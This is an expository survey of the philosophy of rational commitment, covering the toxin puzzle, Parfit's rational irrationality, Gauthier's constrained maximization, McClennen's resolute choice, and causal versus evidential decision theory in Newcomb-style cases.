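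Kavka's explanation allows for such cases, because it implies only that you cannot intend an act if you believe you will have no good reason to do it. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) devised a counterexample. An evil genius makes sure that a man named Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin near him, unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally anyway. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it.

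When the billionaire makes the offer, Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin whatever he does, so he may as well intend to. He knows he will have no reason to drink it, because drinking gains him nothing. But he will also have no reason to abandon the intention, because he would drink the toxin anyway. So he forms the intention, expects to carry it out, and gets the million.

Mele's explanation is that we cannot intend to do something we are convinced we will not even try to do. Most of us know we will have a good reason not to drink the toxin and nothing to gain by drinking it, so we are sure we will not try. Ted, however, is sure he will drink it. On this account, our reasons matter because they affect what we expect ourselves to do.

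Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win, but argues that our beliefs about what we will try to do depend on what we think will motivate us. He distinguishes a normative reason, which justifies an act, from a motivating reason, which explains why someone did it by citing her motives. A weak-willed person may have a motive for doing something she has no good reason to do. According to Rudy-Hiller, you cannot now intend to do something later if you believe you will then have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. Ted expects to have such a reason, although it would not justify his drinking, whereas an ordinary person expects to have none.

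Rudy-Hiller argues that the obstacle lies in the nature of intention. He means his principle as a condition that any state formed by deliberation must meet to count as an intention, not just as a rule that rational people follow. This would explain why raising the prize does not help, since the extra money gives you a stronger motive to have the intention but still no motive to drink.

These explanations start from an agent who sees no reason to drink the toxin and show why she cannot intend to, but they do not show that drinking it would be irrational. Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the best-known dissenters, argue that a rational agent can form the intention and should carry it out. If their arguments convinced the agent, rightly or not, she would expect to have a motive for drinking, and Rudy-Hiller's obstacle would disappear.

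### Parfit's rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered what follows if people do better by being disposed to act irrationally. He discussed what he called the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational for anyone to do what she believes will be worse for herself. The hitchhiker who never acts against this theory is left in the desert, so the theory may seem to fail by its own standard.

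Parfit argued that it has not. The theory gives each person the aim that her life should go as well as possible for her. It gives her the further aim of being rational only so far as that makes her life better. If being "never self-denying" is bad for her, the theory implies that she should change her disposition if she can. Someone who could change but does not is failing to follow the theory. Parfit compared her to a patient who dies after refusing to move to the healthier climate his doctor recommended. The patient's death is no objection to the doctor's advice.

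Some people may be able to change only by adopting a different belief about rationality, such as that it is rational to keep costly promises. The Self-interest Theory might then recommend adopting that belief, but this would not show that the belief is true. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, credits Shelly Kagan with a simple argument for this point. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the new belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the belief.

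Parfit took his main example from Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who cannot arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

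The man takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so he would like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more. Threats are now useless, and the man seems less likely to write down the car's registration number, so the robber's best course is to leave.

It was rational for the man to take the drug, although he knew it would make him act irrationally. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". He argued that any plausible theory has to allow for it, so a theory is not refuted if it sometimes recommends becoming disposed to act against it.

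Parfit also meant the example to refute a principle that would help defend paying at the cash machine. The principle is, roughly, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit considered a version that also requires that getting rid of the disposition would be irrational. While the robber is in the house, the drugged man's state meets both conditions, but his acts in that state are still irrational.

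Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful, because it convinces the robber that threats will not work. In 2001, Parfit changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, but they result from a disposition that protects him.

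A defender of the principle could still say that a drugged man is not really choosing, while the hitchhiker thinks before he pays. Parfit's other counterexample avoids this problem. Two men live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The first makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the second by threatening to blow up the island. The second frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the first man momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he is given a coconut. The second man knows that refusing will kill them both. It was rational for him to become someone who ignores threats, so the principle implies that he should refuse. Parfit thought it obvious that he should hand over the coconut.

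Parfit considered the objection that the second man should have made an exception for disastrous cases. He replied that we can suppose a disposition with such an exception would have been worse for the man. He added that anyone who allows an exception here must also allow one for costly promises, which would undermine the argument for keeping such promises.

We could instead revise the principle so that a disposition has authority only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit answered with a case in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm, but it would still be absurd to die for a coconut when he is about to be rescued.

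If the principle covers only dispositions that still benefit the agent when she acts, it avoids the counterexample. But it then no longer supports paying the driver, because being disposed to pay no longer benefits the hitchhiker once she is in town. MacIntosh makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. Once the other person has acted, the best disposition is one that leads you to defect. If you cannot get rid of your cooperative disposition, it may cause you to cooperate, but it does not make cooperating rational.

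Parfit's counterexamples show that the principle has consequences most people would find very hard to accept. They will not persuade someone who thinks an act should be judged by the disposition or policy behind it, and is prepared to say that the man on the island acted rationally but was unlucky. Gauthier at first said this, but later revised his view.

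## 1984 to 1998: Gauthier and McClennen on carrying out costly plans

Kavka, Lewis and Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire an intention or a disposition and irrational to act on it. David Gauthier disagreed. He held that a costly act can be rational because it was rational for the agent to commit herself to it, even if nothing forces her to perform it. At first he applied this to threats as well as promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) summarises the position he had taken ten years earlier in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality". An agent whose threat has failed should go back over the reasoning that led her to make it. If that reasoning was sound given what she knew, and she had allowed for the circumstances she is now in, she should carry out the threat.

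In Kavka's example of the small country, intending to resist an invasion raises expected utility from −60 to −7.5. Gauthier's early position therefore implies that the country should resist once the troops have crossed the border, even though resisting then has a utility of −150 and submitting has a utility of −100. He gave up this conclusion in 1994 but still held that it is rational to keep costly promises, a view he had defended at length in a book on the foundations of morality.

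### Constrained maximization

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes the aim of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as showing that certain moral principles are the ones fully rational, self-interested people would agree to follow. Such an agreement is of little use if rational people break it whenever they would benefit from doing so, so Gauthier also had to show that keeping it is rational.

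Gauthier contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with people she expects to cooperate, even though defecting would be better for her, and defects against everyone else. If they play the game repeatedly, both may cooperate so that others keep cooperating with them. But as McClennen notes, only the constrained maximiser will cooperate in a final round, when she has nothing more to gain by it.

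A constrained maximiser benefits from her disposition because people who would refuse to deal with a straightforward maximiser will cooperate with her. This works only if they can tell what her disposition is. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not infallibly.

His condition for when the disposition pays uses a scale on which exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Let mutual cooperation be worth c and mutual defection d, with c greater than d. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other, and so cooperate, with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator, and he exploits her, with probability q. In all other cases both people defect. Then

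U(constrained) = d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)qd

U(straightforward) = d + rq(1 − d)

The constrained maximiser gains c − d whenever she finds a partner and loses d whenever someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − d whenever he exploits someone. Being constrained is better when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d / r(c − d)

So cooperators must recognise one another sufficiently more often than they are exploited. The required ratio rises as exploitation becomes more tempting and as cooperators become rarer.

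Suppose that c is 2/3, d is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. Constrained maximisers then do better only if p is more than three times q. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximiser can expect 0.433 while a straightforward maximiser can expect 0.400. If straightforward maximisers fool them 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.67, and the straightforward maximiser does better, with 0.433 to the constrained maximiser's 0.417. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than eleven times q. Parfit's hitchhiker is far less demanding because the hitchhiker runs no risk of exploitation, so a driver who was right just over half the time was enough.

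The condition also treats r as a fixed fact about the population, but among rational people r results from the choice each of them is making. If everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, the first constrained maximiser has no partners and can only lose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning suits a single agent who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational agents face each other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

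### From a rational person to a rational act

Even where the inequality holds, it shows only that the disposition is worth having. To conclude that the act is also rational, Gauthier relied on the principle that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) calls this the Inheritance Principle and uses it to explain why Gauthier and Parfit could agree about the effects of a disposition and still disagree about the act. Parfit starts from an aim, such as that one's life should go well, and assesses dispositions and acts separately by how well they serve it, so he has no reason to expect the two assessments to match. Gauthier instead starts from an ideal of the rational person and takes her choices as evidence of what it is rational to do.

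Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier picks out the ideal person's disposition by asking which one maximises utility, so Parfit can ask why utility should not be the standard for acts as well. Darwall suggests basing the ideal on something else, as Kant did when he began with a self-governing agent, but such a defence would no longer appeal to what constrained maximisers obtain.

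MacIntosh points out that an agent does better as a defector once the other person has acted, which creates a dilemma for this principle. If she can revoke her cooperative disposition, the reasoning that led her to adopt it now supports dropping it. Others can foresee this, so they will not cooperate with her in the first place. If she cannot revoke it, her cooperation is involuntary and so is not a choice that could be rational.

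Gauthier might have replied that the rational disposition is the one that is best overall, and that an agent does best overall with a disposition that she could revoke but won't. MacIntosh answers that "overall" can only mean "from now on", and that once the other person has acted, a different disposition is best from now on. If an act is rational because it carries out a commitment that was the best one to make, the agent ends up with two such commitments, and they conflict. MacIntosh thinks she should follow the later one, because it takes account of her present situation.

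The philosopher Joe Mintoff defended Gauthier with an account of rational intention that others were developing for independent reasons. On such accounts, forming an intention settles a question, and a rational person does not reopen it unless she learns something she had not allowed for. A hitchhiker at the cash machine has learned nothing new in this sense, because everything has gone as she hoped. She pays voluntarily, since she is free to reconsider, and paying is rational because she has no reason to do so.

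Mintoff's defence escapes the dilemma only if a foreseen change gives the agent no reason to reconsider. MacIntosh grants that she knew what would happen, but argues that the effects of her disposition have still changed, since it can no longer influence anyone but her. A causal decision theorist will see no reason why she should ignore this change because she expected it.

### Comparing a plan with having no plan

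In 1994, Gauthier shifted from asking which disposition is best to asking how well a whole course of action turns out. His main example, taken from Hume, involves two farmers who each do better by harvesting both farms together than by working alone. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the second will help her only if he expects her to help him a week later. She is a poor liar, and he is a good judge of sincerity. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect, and she does not care what happens to him.

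Once one farmer has harvested her own crops, helping the other takes work and brings her no benefit. If she judges each act only by its effects from then on, she won't help him. She already knows this, so she can't sincerely assure him that she will, and both farmers harvest alone.

Gauthier denied that rationality limits people in the way that a lack of talent does. An opponent can say that harvesting alone is the best a rational farmer can do, just as a poor liar must accept that good liars get more. But the farmer is able to return the help if she thinks she has good enough reason, and her view of what counts as a good enough reason keeps her from a better life. Parfit would advise her to acquire a false but useful belief about rationality. Gauthier answered that this treats acts too much like beliefs. A useful belief can be false because truth does not depend on how we reason, but he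 saw no similarly independent standard for acts. He thought we should find the way of deliberating that makes a person's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. An act is then rational if someone deliberating that way would choose it.

He argued that we should prefer an account of rationality that does not make careful deliberation self-defeating over one that does, though he did not claim that his opponents contradict themselves. This argument will persuade someone who thinks the purpose of a theory of rational choice is to help the agent achieve her aims. Parfit could reply that his theory already helps her as far as it can, by recommending the useful belief.

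Gauthier then needed to say which commitments a rational person keeps. She should not keep all of them. If she has promised to meet someone tomorrow and then remembers that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, it is rational to break the promise. She also cannot keep only the commitments that were rational to make. Suppose she offers $100 for something that is worth that much to her, although she should have known that the owner would take $50. Her offer was a mistake, but if she treated that as a good enough reason not to pay, nobody who knew her would trade with her.

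His solution compares two estimates: how well her life will go if she now takes the best act consistent with her commitment, and how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. If the first is at least as good as the second, she should keep the commitment. Otherwise, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is best for her from now on.

By this test, the buyer should pay her $100, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer. The farmer should return the help, because she does better than she would have done alone. Parfit's hitchhiker should pay too, because she loses $1,000 but would almost certainly have died in the desert without a commitment. The test compares how the agent does by keeping her commitment with how she would have done had she never made it, even though she can no longer choose that. Whether she could do still better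 by breaking her word does not affect the result.

### Failed threats and unlucky promises

Two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into ruin. If he ignores the threat and she carries it out, she will have no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would still have one, though she would have to maintain it herself. The threat has then proved foolish, so she should not carry it out.

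The same reasoning applies to the small country. Resisting yields −150, whereas if it had made no threat, its worst outcome would have been submitting to an invasion, at −100, so it should submit. But its leaders can foresee this, so they cannot sincerely intend to resist, and the country's expected utility falls from −7.5 to −60. Gauthier accepted that his earlier defence of deterrence had been mistaken. He was not altogether unhappy about this, although his new account could also rule out commitments that would benefit an agent.

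Gauthier justified treating promises and threats differently by what the agent learns. When a threat fails, as the invaded country's has, the agent learns that making it was in fact a mistake, however reasonable it seemed. When the other farmer comes to help, the farmer who promised help in return learns that her assurance worked. The hitchhiker learns the same on reaching town.

The distinction is less clear when a promise involves luck. Gauthier gave a version of the harvest in which the first farmer gets 5 if she works alone. Mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to her and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and she will know which before she has to return the help. Promising to help whatever happens has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5, so the promise seems worth making. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with 0 when she could have had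 5 by making no promise. Under the test, she should then break it, so the only promise she can sincerely make is to help if she is lucky.

Her neighbour gets 10 if he helps her and she returns the help, 0 if he helps and she doesn't, and 9 if he never helps her. Her conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, which is less than 9, so he doesn't help and she gets 5. Her ability to drop unlucky promises lowers her expected utility by 1.4.

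Gauthier tried to recover some of these benefits by applying the test to policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may sometimes cost it more than it would have lost without the threat, but if the policy has deterred enough price cuts, the firm is still better off than if it had never adopted it, so Gauthier considers it rational to retaliate. A farmer who regularly makes risky promises could rationally keep one that turned out badly for the same reason.

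A policy cannot justify what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one so disastrous to carry out that doing so would outweigh everything the policy had gained. He would now tell Parfit's islander to hand over the coconut if the islander's policy of refusing to give in to threats had done him too little good to outweigh his death. Parfit aimed the variant with the rescue party at a revised principle of Gauthier's, and it is harder for Gauthier because the islander's policy has already saved his life once. Even if the islander refuses and dies, he has lived longer than he would have without the policy.

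Gauthier also conceded that no account of reasons can guarantee an agent the best expected life as judged from every point in time. Before making a threat, she may do best by being someone who will carry it out whatever happens, but if the threat fails, carrying it out may ruin her. In 1984 Gauthier gave priority to the earlier judgment, but in 1994 he let the later one overrule it when the plan had gone badly enough.

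### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by studying how people carry out plans over time. He distinguished three kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it. A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's consistent planner, considers only the plans she will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when departing from it would look better considered on its own.

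Gauthier's payoffs for the harvest, with luck left out, show how the three differ. The first farmer gets 5 if she works alone, 8 if the farmers help each other and 10 if she accepts help and does not return it. Suppose that she must first decide whether to spend 1 on preparing her farm for two workers, and that her neighbour then judges accurately whether she would return his help.

| Chooser | What happens | Result |
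|---|---|---|
| Myopic | She prepares and plans to return the help, but her neighbour sees that she would not do it and stays away | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Sophisticated | She foresees that she would not return the help, so she does not prepare | 5 |
| Resolute | She prepares, her neighbour helps her, and she returns the help | 8 − 1 = 7 |

McClennen claimed that the resolute chooser does better by her own standards, since she prefers 7 to 5 both when she makes the plan and when the time comes to return the help. He stressed that he was appealing to each person's own interests, not to the good of the group. The sophisticated chooser would also like to have 7, but her theory of rational choice prevents her from getting it. She can correctly reply that her neighbour is rewarding a disposition, and that she would have had more than the resolute chooser if he had misjudged her and helped. But he doesn't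 help her with the harvest, so she gets 5.

A sophisticated chooser can lose out even when nobody is trying to predict her. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chooser, like many people, dislikes unknown odds, so she prefers a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black. She can commit now to a bet that pays $100 on black if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails, which gives her exactly a one in three chance of winning. Or she can wait for the toss and then bet on either red or the color the coin selected. She gets a small bonus for committing now, and a slightly larger one if she waits and then doesn't bet on red.

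Her best plan is to wait, then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. Whichever ball is drawn, this always pays slightly more than committing herself now. But once the coin has landed, she will face unknown odds again and switch to red, which carries no bonus. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and commits herself now, so she ends up with less than a resolute chooser, who would have followed the plan.

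This is a good argument for being resolute for anyone who treats unknown odds this way. It gives less support to resolute choice in the present dispute, because all sides accept expected utility. As Jaffray explains, someone who maximises expected utility and updates her probabilities in the standard way will not abandon her best plan in such a case, so she has no need to be resolute. Being resolute still helps the hitchhiker and the farmer, but only because other people respond to what they expect the hitchhiker or the farmer to do.

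To benefit from resolute choice, an agent has to give up separability, the assumption that what it is rational to do at a later point depends only on what can still happen from there. McClennen denied that this means acting against one's preferences. At the time of choice, the resolute farmer prefers to return the help because doing so is part of her plan, though she would still rank not returning it higher if she looked at its outcome in isolation. McClennen thought "constrained maximizer" a misleading name for her, since she chooses the available act she most prefers. On this view, preferences that vary with context can be rational because they are useful to have.

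This reply brings resolute choice close to MacIntosh's proposal that agents revise their preferences. A causal decision theorist can agree that a hitchhiker who prefers to pay should pay, so the remaining dispute is whether it was rational for her to keep that preference after the ride. Jaffray raises a related difficulty by asking why a person's later selves should cooperate with her earlier ones. He suggests that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. That may explain how resolute people carry out their plans, but the hitchhiker's later self, at the cash machine, already has everything that her earlier self could give her.

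### Drinking the toxin

The toxin puzzle is the hardest case for Gauthier's view, because nobody benefits when the agent drinks. By his test she should still drink, because drinking after winning the million leaves her with the equivalent of $990,000, and she would have had nothing if she had formed no intention.

Gauthier knew that many people would think this mad, and offered a comparison. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of your intention if you spent the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million without the wretched night. It is therefore a better means, and he thought that a person who cannot use it has a defective idea of rationality.

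His opponents can accept all but the last step. The straps, like the hitchhiker's bank order, leave you nothing to decide, so they give no reason to think that you should drink when you are free not to.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intentions and plans, objected that Gauthier's agent compares the wrong things. According to Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, Bratman grants that she may rank whole courses of action, including the parts already past. But he argues that she controls only what she does from now on, so she should decide by how she ranks her remaining alternatives. With the million already in her account, these are a day's illness and no illness.

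This objection applies equally to the farmer and the hitchhiker, so it challenges Gauthier's whole test. He could reply that it assumes that only an act's future consequences count in its favour, which he denies. But he still needs to explain why his test should count benefits that the agent will keep whatever she does.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier never justifies judging the act of drinking by the plan it belongs to. For Gauthier, intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is a rational plan because it has a better outcome than the alternative plan. Levy replies that, by the same reasoning, we should compare the outcome of drinking with that of not drinking, which makes drinking irrational. Anyone who compares plans in this way but not acts has to explain the difference. Saying that we do better if we stick to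 good plans does not explain it, because a good plan may include an irrational act. Levy concludes that it is rational to intend to drink but irrational to drink.

He also rejects the suggestion that forming the intention means making yourself a promise you must keep. He argues that because you formed it only to get rich, any obligation it creates depends on your own interests, and when the afternoon comes you are better off not drinking the toxin.

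Gauthier's argument from the act to the intention has a further weakness. He thought a rational agent could win the million only if she took drinking to be rational. But Mele's Ted, who expects to drink the toxin whatever he decides, can form the intention even though he sees no reason to drink. So being able to form the intention is no evidence that drinking is rational.

Fumagalli takes a position between Gauthier's and Kavka's. He holds that forming the intention and acting on it can be rational when this is part of the course of action that benefits the agent most overall. But he denies that it is always rational, because that depends on how much control she has over her intentions. Some people will be unable to intend something they know will leave them worse off, and how many is an open empirical question.

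Fumagalli's main argument replaces the toxin with money. Suppose you get the million if you intend tonight to hand back one dollar after it arrives. Handing back the dollar brings you nothing, so those who judge acts only by their consequences must say that you can't rationally intend to do it. Fumagalli considers this absurd, and thinks the same holds for any sum that is small compared with the prize but large enough for you to care about.

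Most people would probably find the intention easy to form, though perhaps because they hardly care about a dollar or would feel mean keeping it. If we exclude those motives, as Kavka did in his toxin puzzle, the smaller sum means that refusing loses more relative to what it saves, but the reasoning behind the refusal stays the same. A two-boxer who takes the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem would take an extra dollar for the same reason.

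## 1999 to 2012: how causal decision theorists answered, and when they would bind themselves

Gauthier and McClennen wanted a theory on which rational people carry out their plans even when this requires a sacrifice. Most causal decision theorists saw no need for such a theory and continued to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Between 1999 and 2012, they and their critics said much more about why a two-boxer can be rational even though she ends up poorer, and about what she should do if she can act before the predictor does.

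### Wishing for another person's options

James Joyce's reply, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), starts from a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist offers people $1,000. The psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene, who is now rich, asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse.

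Joyce thought that Rachel should admit she wishes she were like Irene, since she would have been better off. But she wishes only that she had Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, not that she would choose between them as Irene did. With those options, Rachel would have taken the extra thousand. Lewis had already said that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Joyce added that a two-boxer can wish to be disposed to take one box and still think that taking one box is a mistake. Parfit had said the same of the disposition and the act in his desert case.

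In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that borrows Lewis's title, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) illustrates the reply with a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. A one-boxer can object that the host rewards guests for what they endorsed in the past, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they are about to do.

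Elga's short philosophical play *Newcomb University* (2020) gives a harder test of Joyce's reply. A professor who follows CDT works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock, from a distance, to anyone who does not. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant tune when touched and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better in both cases, so the professor puts his finger in every outlet he passes. The scanners are very accurate, so he gets a shock each time, while students, children and cats walk by unharmed.

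Joyce's reply still works here. Every outcome typically open to the professor includes a shock, and he chooses the milder one. But many readers will find him absurd, and may think the same of two-boxing. Elga guards against this inference by adding a second professor, who follows EDT. She prepares to give a visitor a painful shock, because doing so would be evidence that a similar machine did not give the visitor twenty shocks last week. The two choices have the same structure, but most people want to call both professors irrational. Elga conjectures that the way he presents the cases misleads us about at least one of them. If he is right, our sense that the first professor is irrational is weak evidence against CDT.

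### Before the prediction and after it

Elga also notes that a causal decision theorist who expects to meet many such outlets should turn himself into someone who leaves them alone. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, gives corresponding advice about the boxes, dividing the problem into two stages. Until the predictor has the information it will use, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards she no longer can, so the rational choice is to take both boxes.

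Schwarz points out in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that nobody disputes the advice for the first stage. He uses "commitment" in a strong sense, to mean that the agent turns her future self into an automaton that will take one box without making any decision.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time and her utility is linear in money, a follower of CDT who is bound to take one box can expect the one-boxers' average of $990,000. If she is free, she knows she will take both boxes, so she can expect only the two-boxers' $11,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 to be bound. Once the predictor has its information, the binding is worth −$1,000 to her, and she should pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

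She may not know which stage she is in. Let t be her probability that the predictor has yet to gain its information. Binding herself now is then worth

t × $979,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000

which is positive when t is greater than 1/980. A follower of CDT who thinks there is even a 0.2% chance that she is early enough should therefore bind herself to one-box.

Critics think an agent looks incoherent if she pays $979,000 for a restriction and then $1,000 to remove it. Between the two payments, her aims don't change and she learns nothing about the boxes. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) argue for one-boxing on the ground that a rational person's intentions and other mental states cohere over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which works only if the player follows through after hitting the ball.

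Another complaint is that followers of CDT would keep the break between the stages even if they could rewrite their own decision rule. A commenter on *can you control the past*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says they would choose to take one box if the predictor examined them after the rewriting, but both boxes if it examined them before, even if it could foresee exactly how they would rewrite themselves. The commenter does not find this sane, and concludes that an agent who starts with CDT can never fully repair herself.

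Defenders accept the change of verdict because the agent's influence has changed. Someone who hurries to post a letter before the last collection, but not after it, isn't being inconsistent. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. He argues that in both, a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it, as Kavka also concluded.

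This answers the charge of contradiction, since "bind yourself now" and "take both boxes later" are advice about different acts, but the earlier and later agent still conflict. Before the prediction, she wants her later self to take only one box and would pay heavily to make sure of it, while her later self, with the same aims, wants the extra thousand. The causal theorist has to call this conflict an ordinary misfortune, like having no bank that will issue the hitchhiker's order.

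### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended that view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003; published in *Mind* in 2004), using a case in which nobody predicts anything. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that he gets through them all in a finite time. Eve may keep whatever she takes. The only penalty is that she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces.

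In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham assigns utilities to the outcomes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, and each later piece is worth half as much as the one before. Expulsion lowers her utility by 10.

| What Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The first ten pieces | about 0.999 |
| Every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Suppose Eve thinks her decision about one piece neither affects her decisions about the others nor is evidence about them. When Satan offers the first piece, she reasons that she will take either finitely many of the rest or infinitely many. If she takes finitely many, one more piece will not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Taking the first piece is better by 1/2 in both cases, so she should take it according to both CDT and EDT. The same reasoning applies to every later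 piece, so she takes them all and ends up at −9.

Making a plan does not help her. She might decide to take a million pieces and then stop, but when the next piece comes, taking one more will still do no harm. If she had to choose all her pieces at once, she could pick some large number and stay in the Garden, although no number is best, because one more is always slightly better. She could do the same if she were able to bind herself, but the binding would have to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one in ten million chance of slipping at each later offer, independently of the others, she would almost certainly slip infinitely often.

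Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself or influence her later choices, she is rationally required to get herself expelled. They say that such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They argue that a decision-maker faces particular decisions at particular times, and that if each decision is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism.

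To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for her whether to take one piece. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot influence the others, and that whatever they do, Eve gets more apple if he says yes. By all saying yes, the advisers ruin her, although it is hard to find one who made a mistake. If Adviser 37 thinks the advisers are all alike, EDT may give him a reason to refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that the others refuse too. The authors are causal decision theorists and reject that reason.

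The comparison is persuasive about advisers, but it depends on removing the ordinary connection between what a person decides now and what she does later. Arntzenius and colleagues recognise the importance of this connection when they discuss Fred, who wins a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many occasions but cannot bind himself to do so. If he could form an intention that made winning more likely, but didn't, they would call him irrational. Their conclusion that Eve is not irrational therefore applies only to someone whose intentions have no effect on her later conduct, and most people's intentions do have some effect.

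The case also depends on no single piece being decisive. If taking more than a million pieces led to expulsion, Eve would see the danger after taking a million and refuse the next. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, place the puzzle in a family of cases where a sequence of choices gets better and better but its limit is much worse. They point out that the people in these cases are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that drains someone's money, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. It is therefore more plausible to blame the infinite structure of the problem for Eve's loss than for that of the hitchhiker, who faces one driver and one payment.

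### Betting on the favourite

Causal decision theorists also tried to turn the argument from riches against EDT. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, which appeared in print in 2008, dismisses that argument, and his best-known case against it concerns ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent must bet on one team or the other, at these stakes:

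| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she is going to win it or lose it, though not which team will win.

A follower of EDT who hears that she will win compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox, and bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox, and again bets on the Red Sox. So she backs the underdog every time. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, because it reports nothing that could influence the game, and backs the favourite. Their average returns per bet are

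CDT: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = +$0.70

EDT: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70

Over the ten games, a follower of CDT can expect to win $7 and a follower of EDT to lose $7. The follower of EDT can foresee this. She would bet on the Yankees if she hadn't heard the prediction, so she should pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs.

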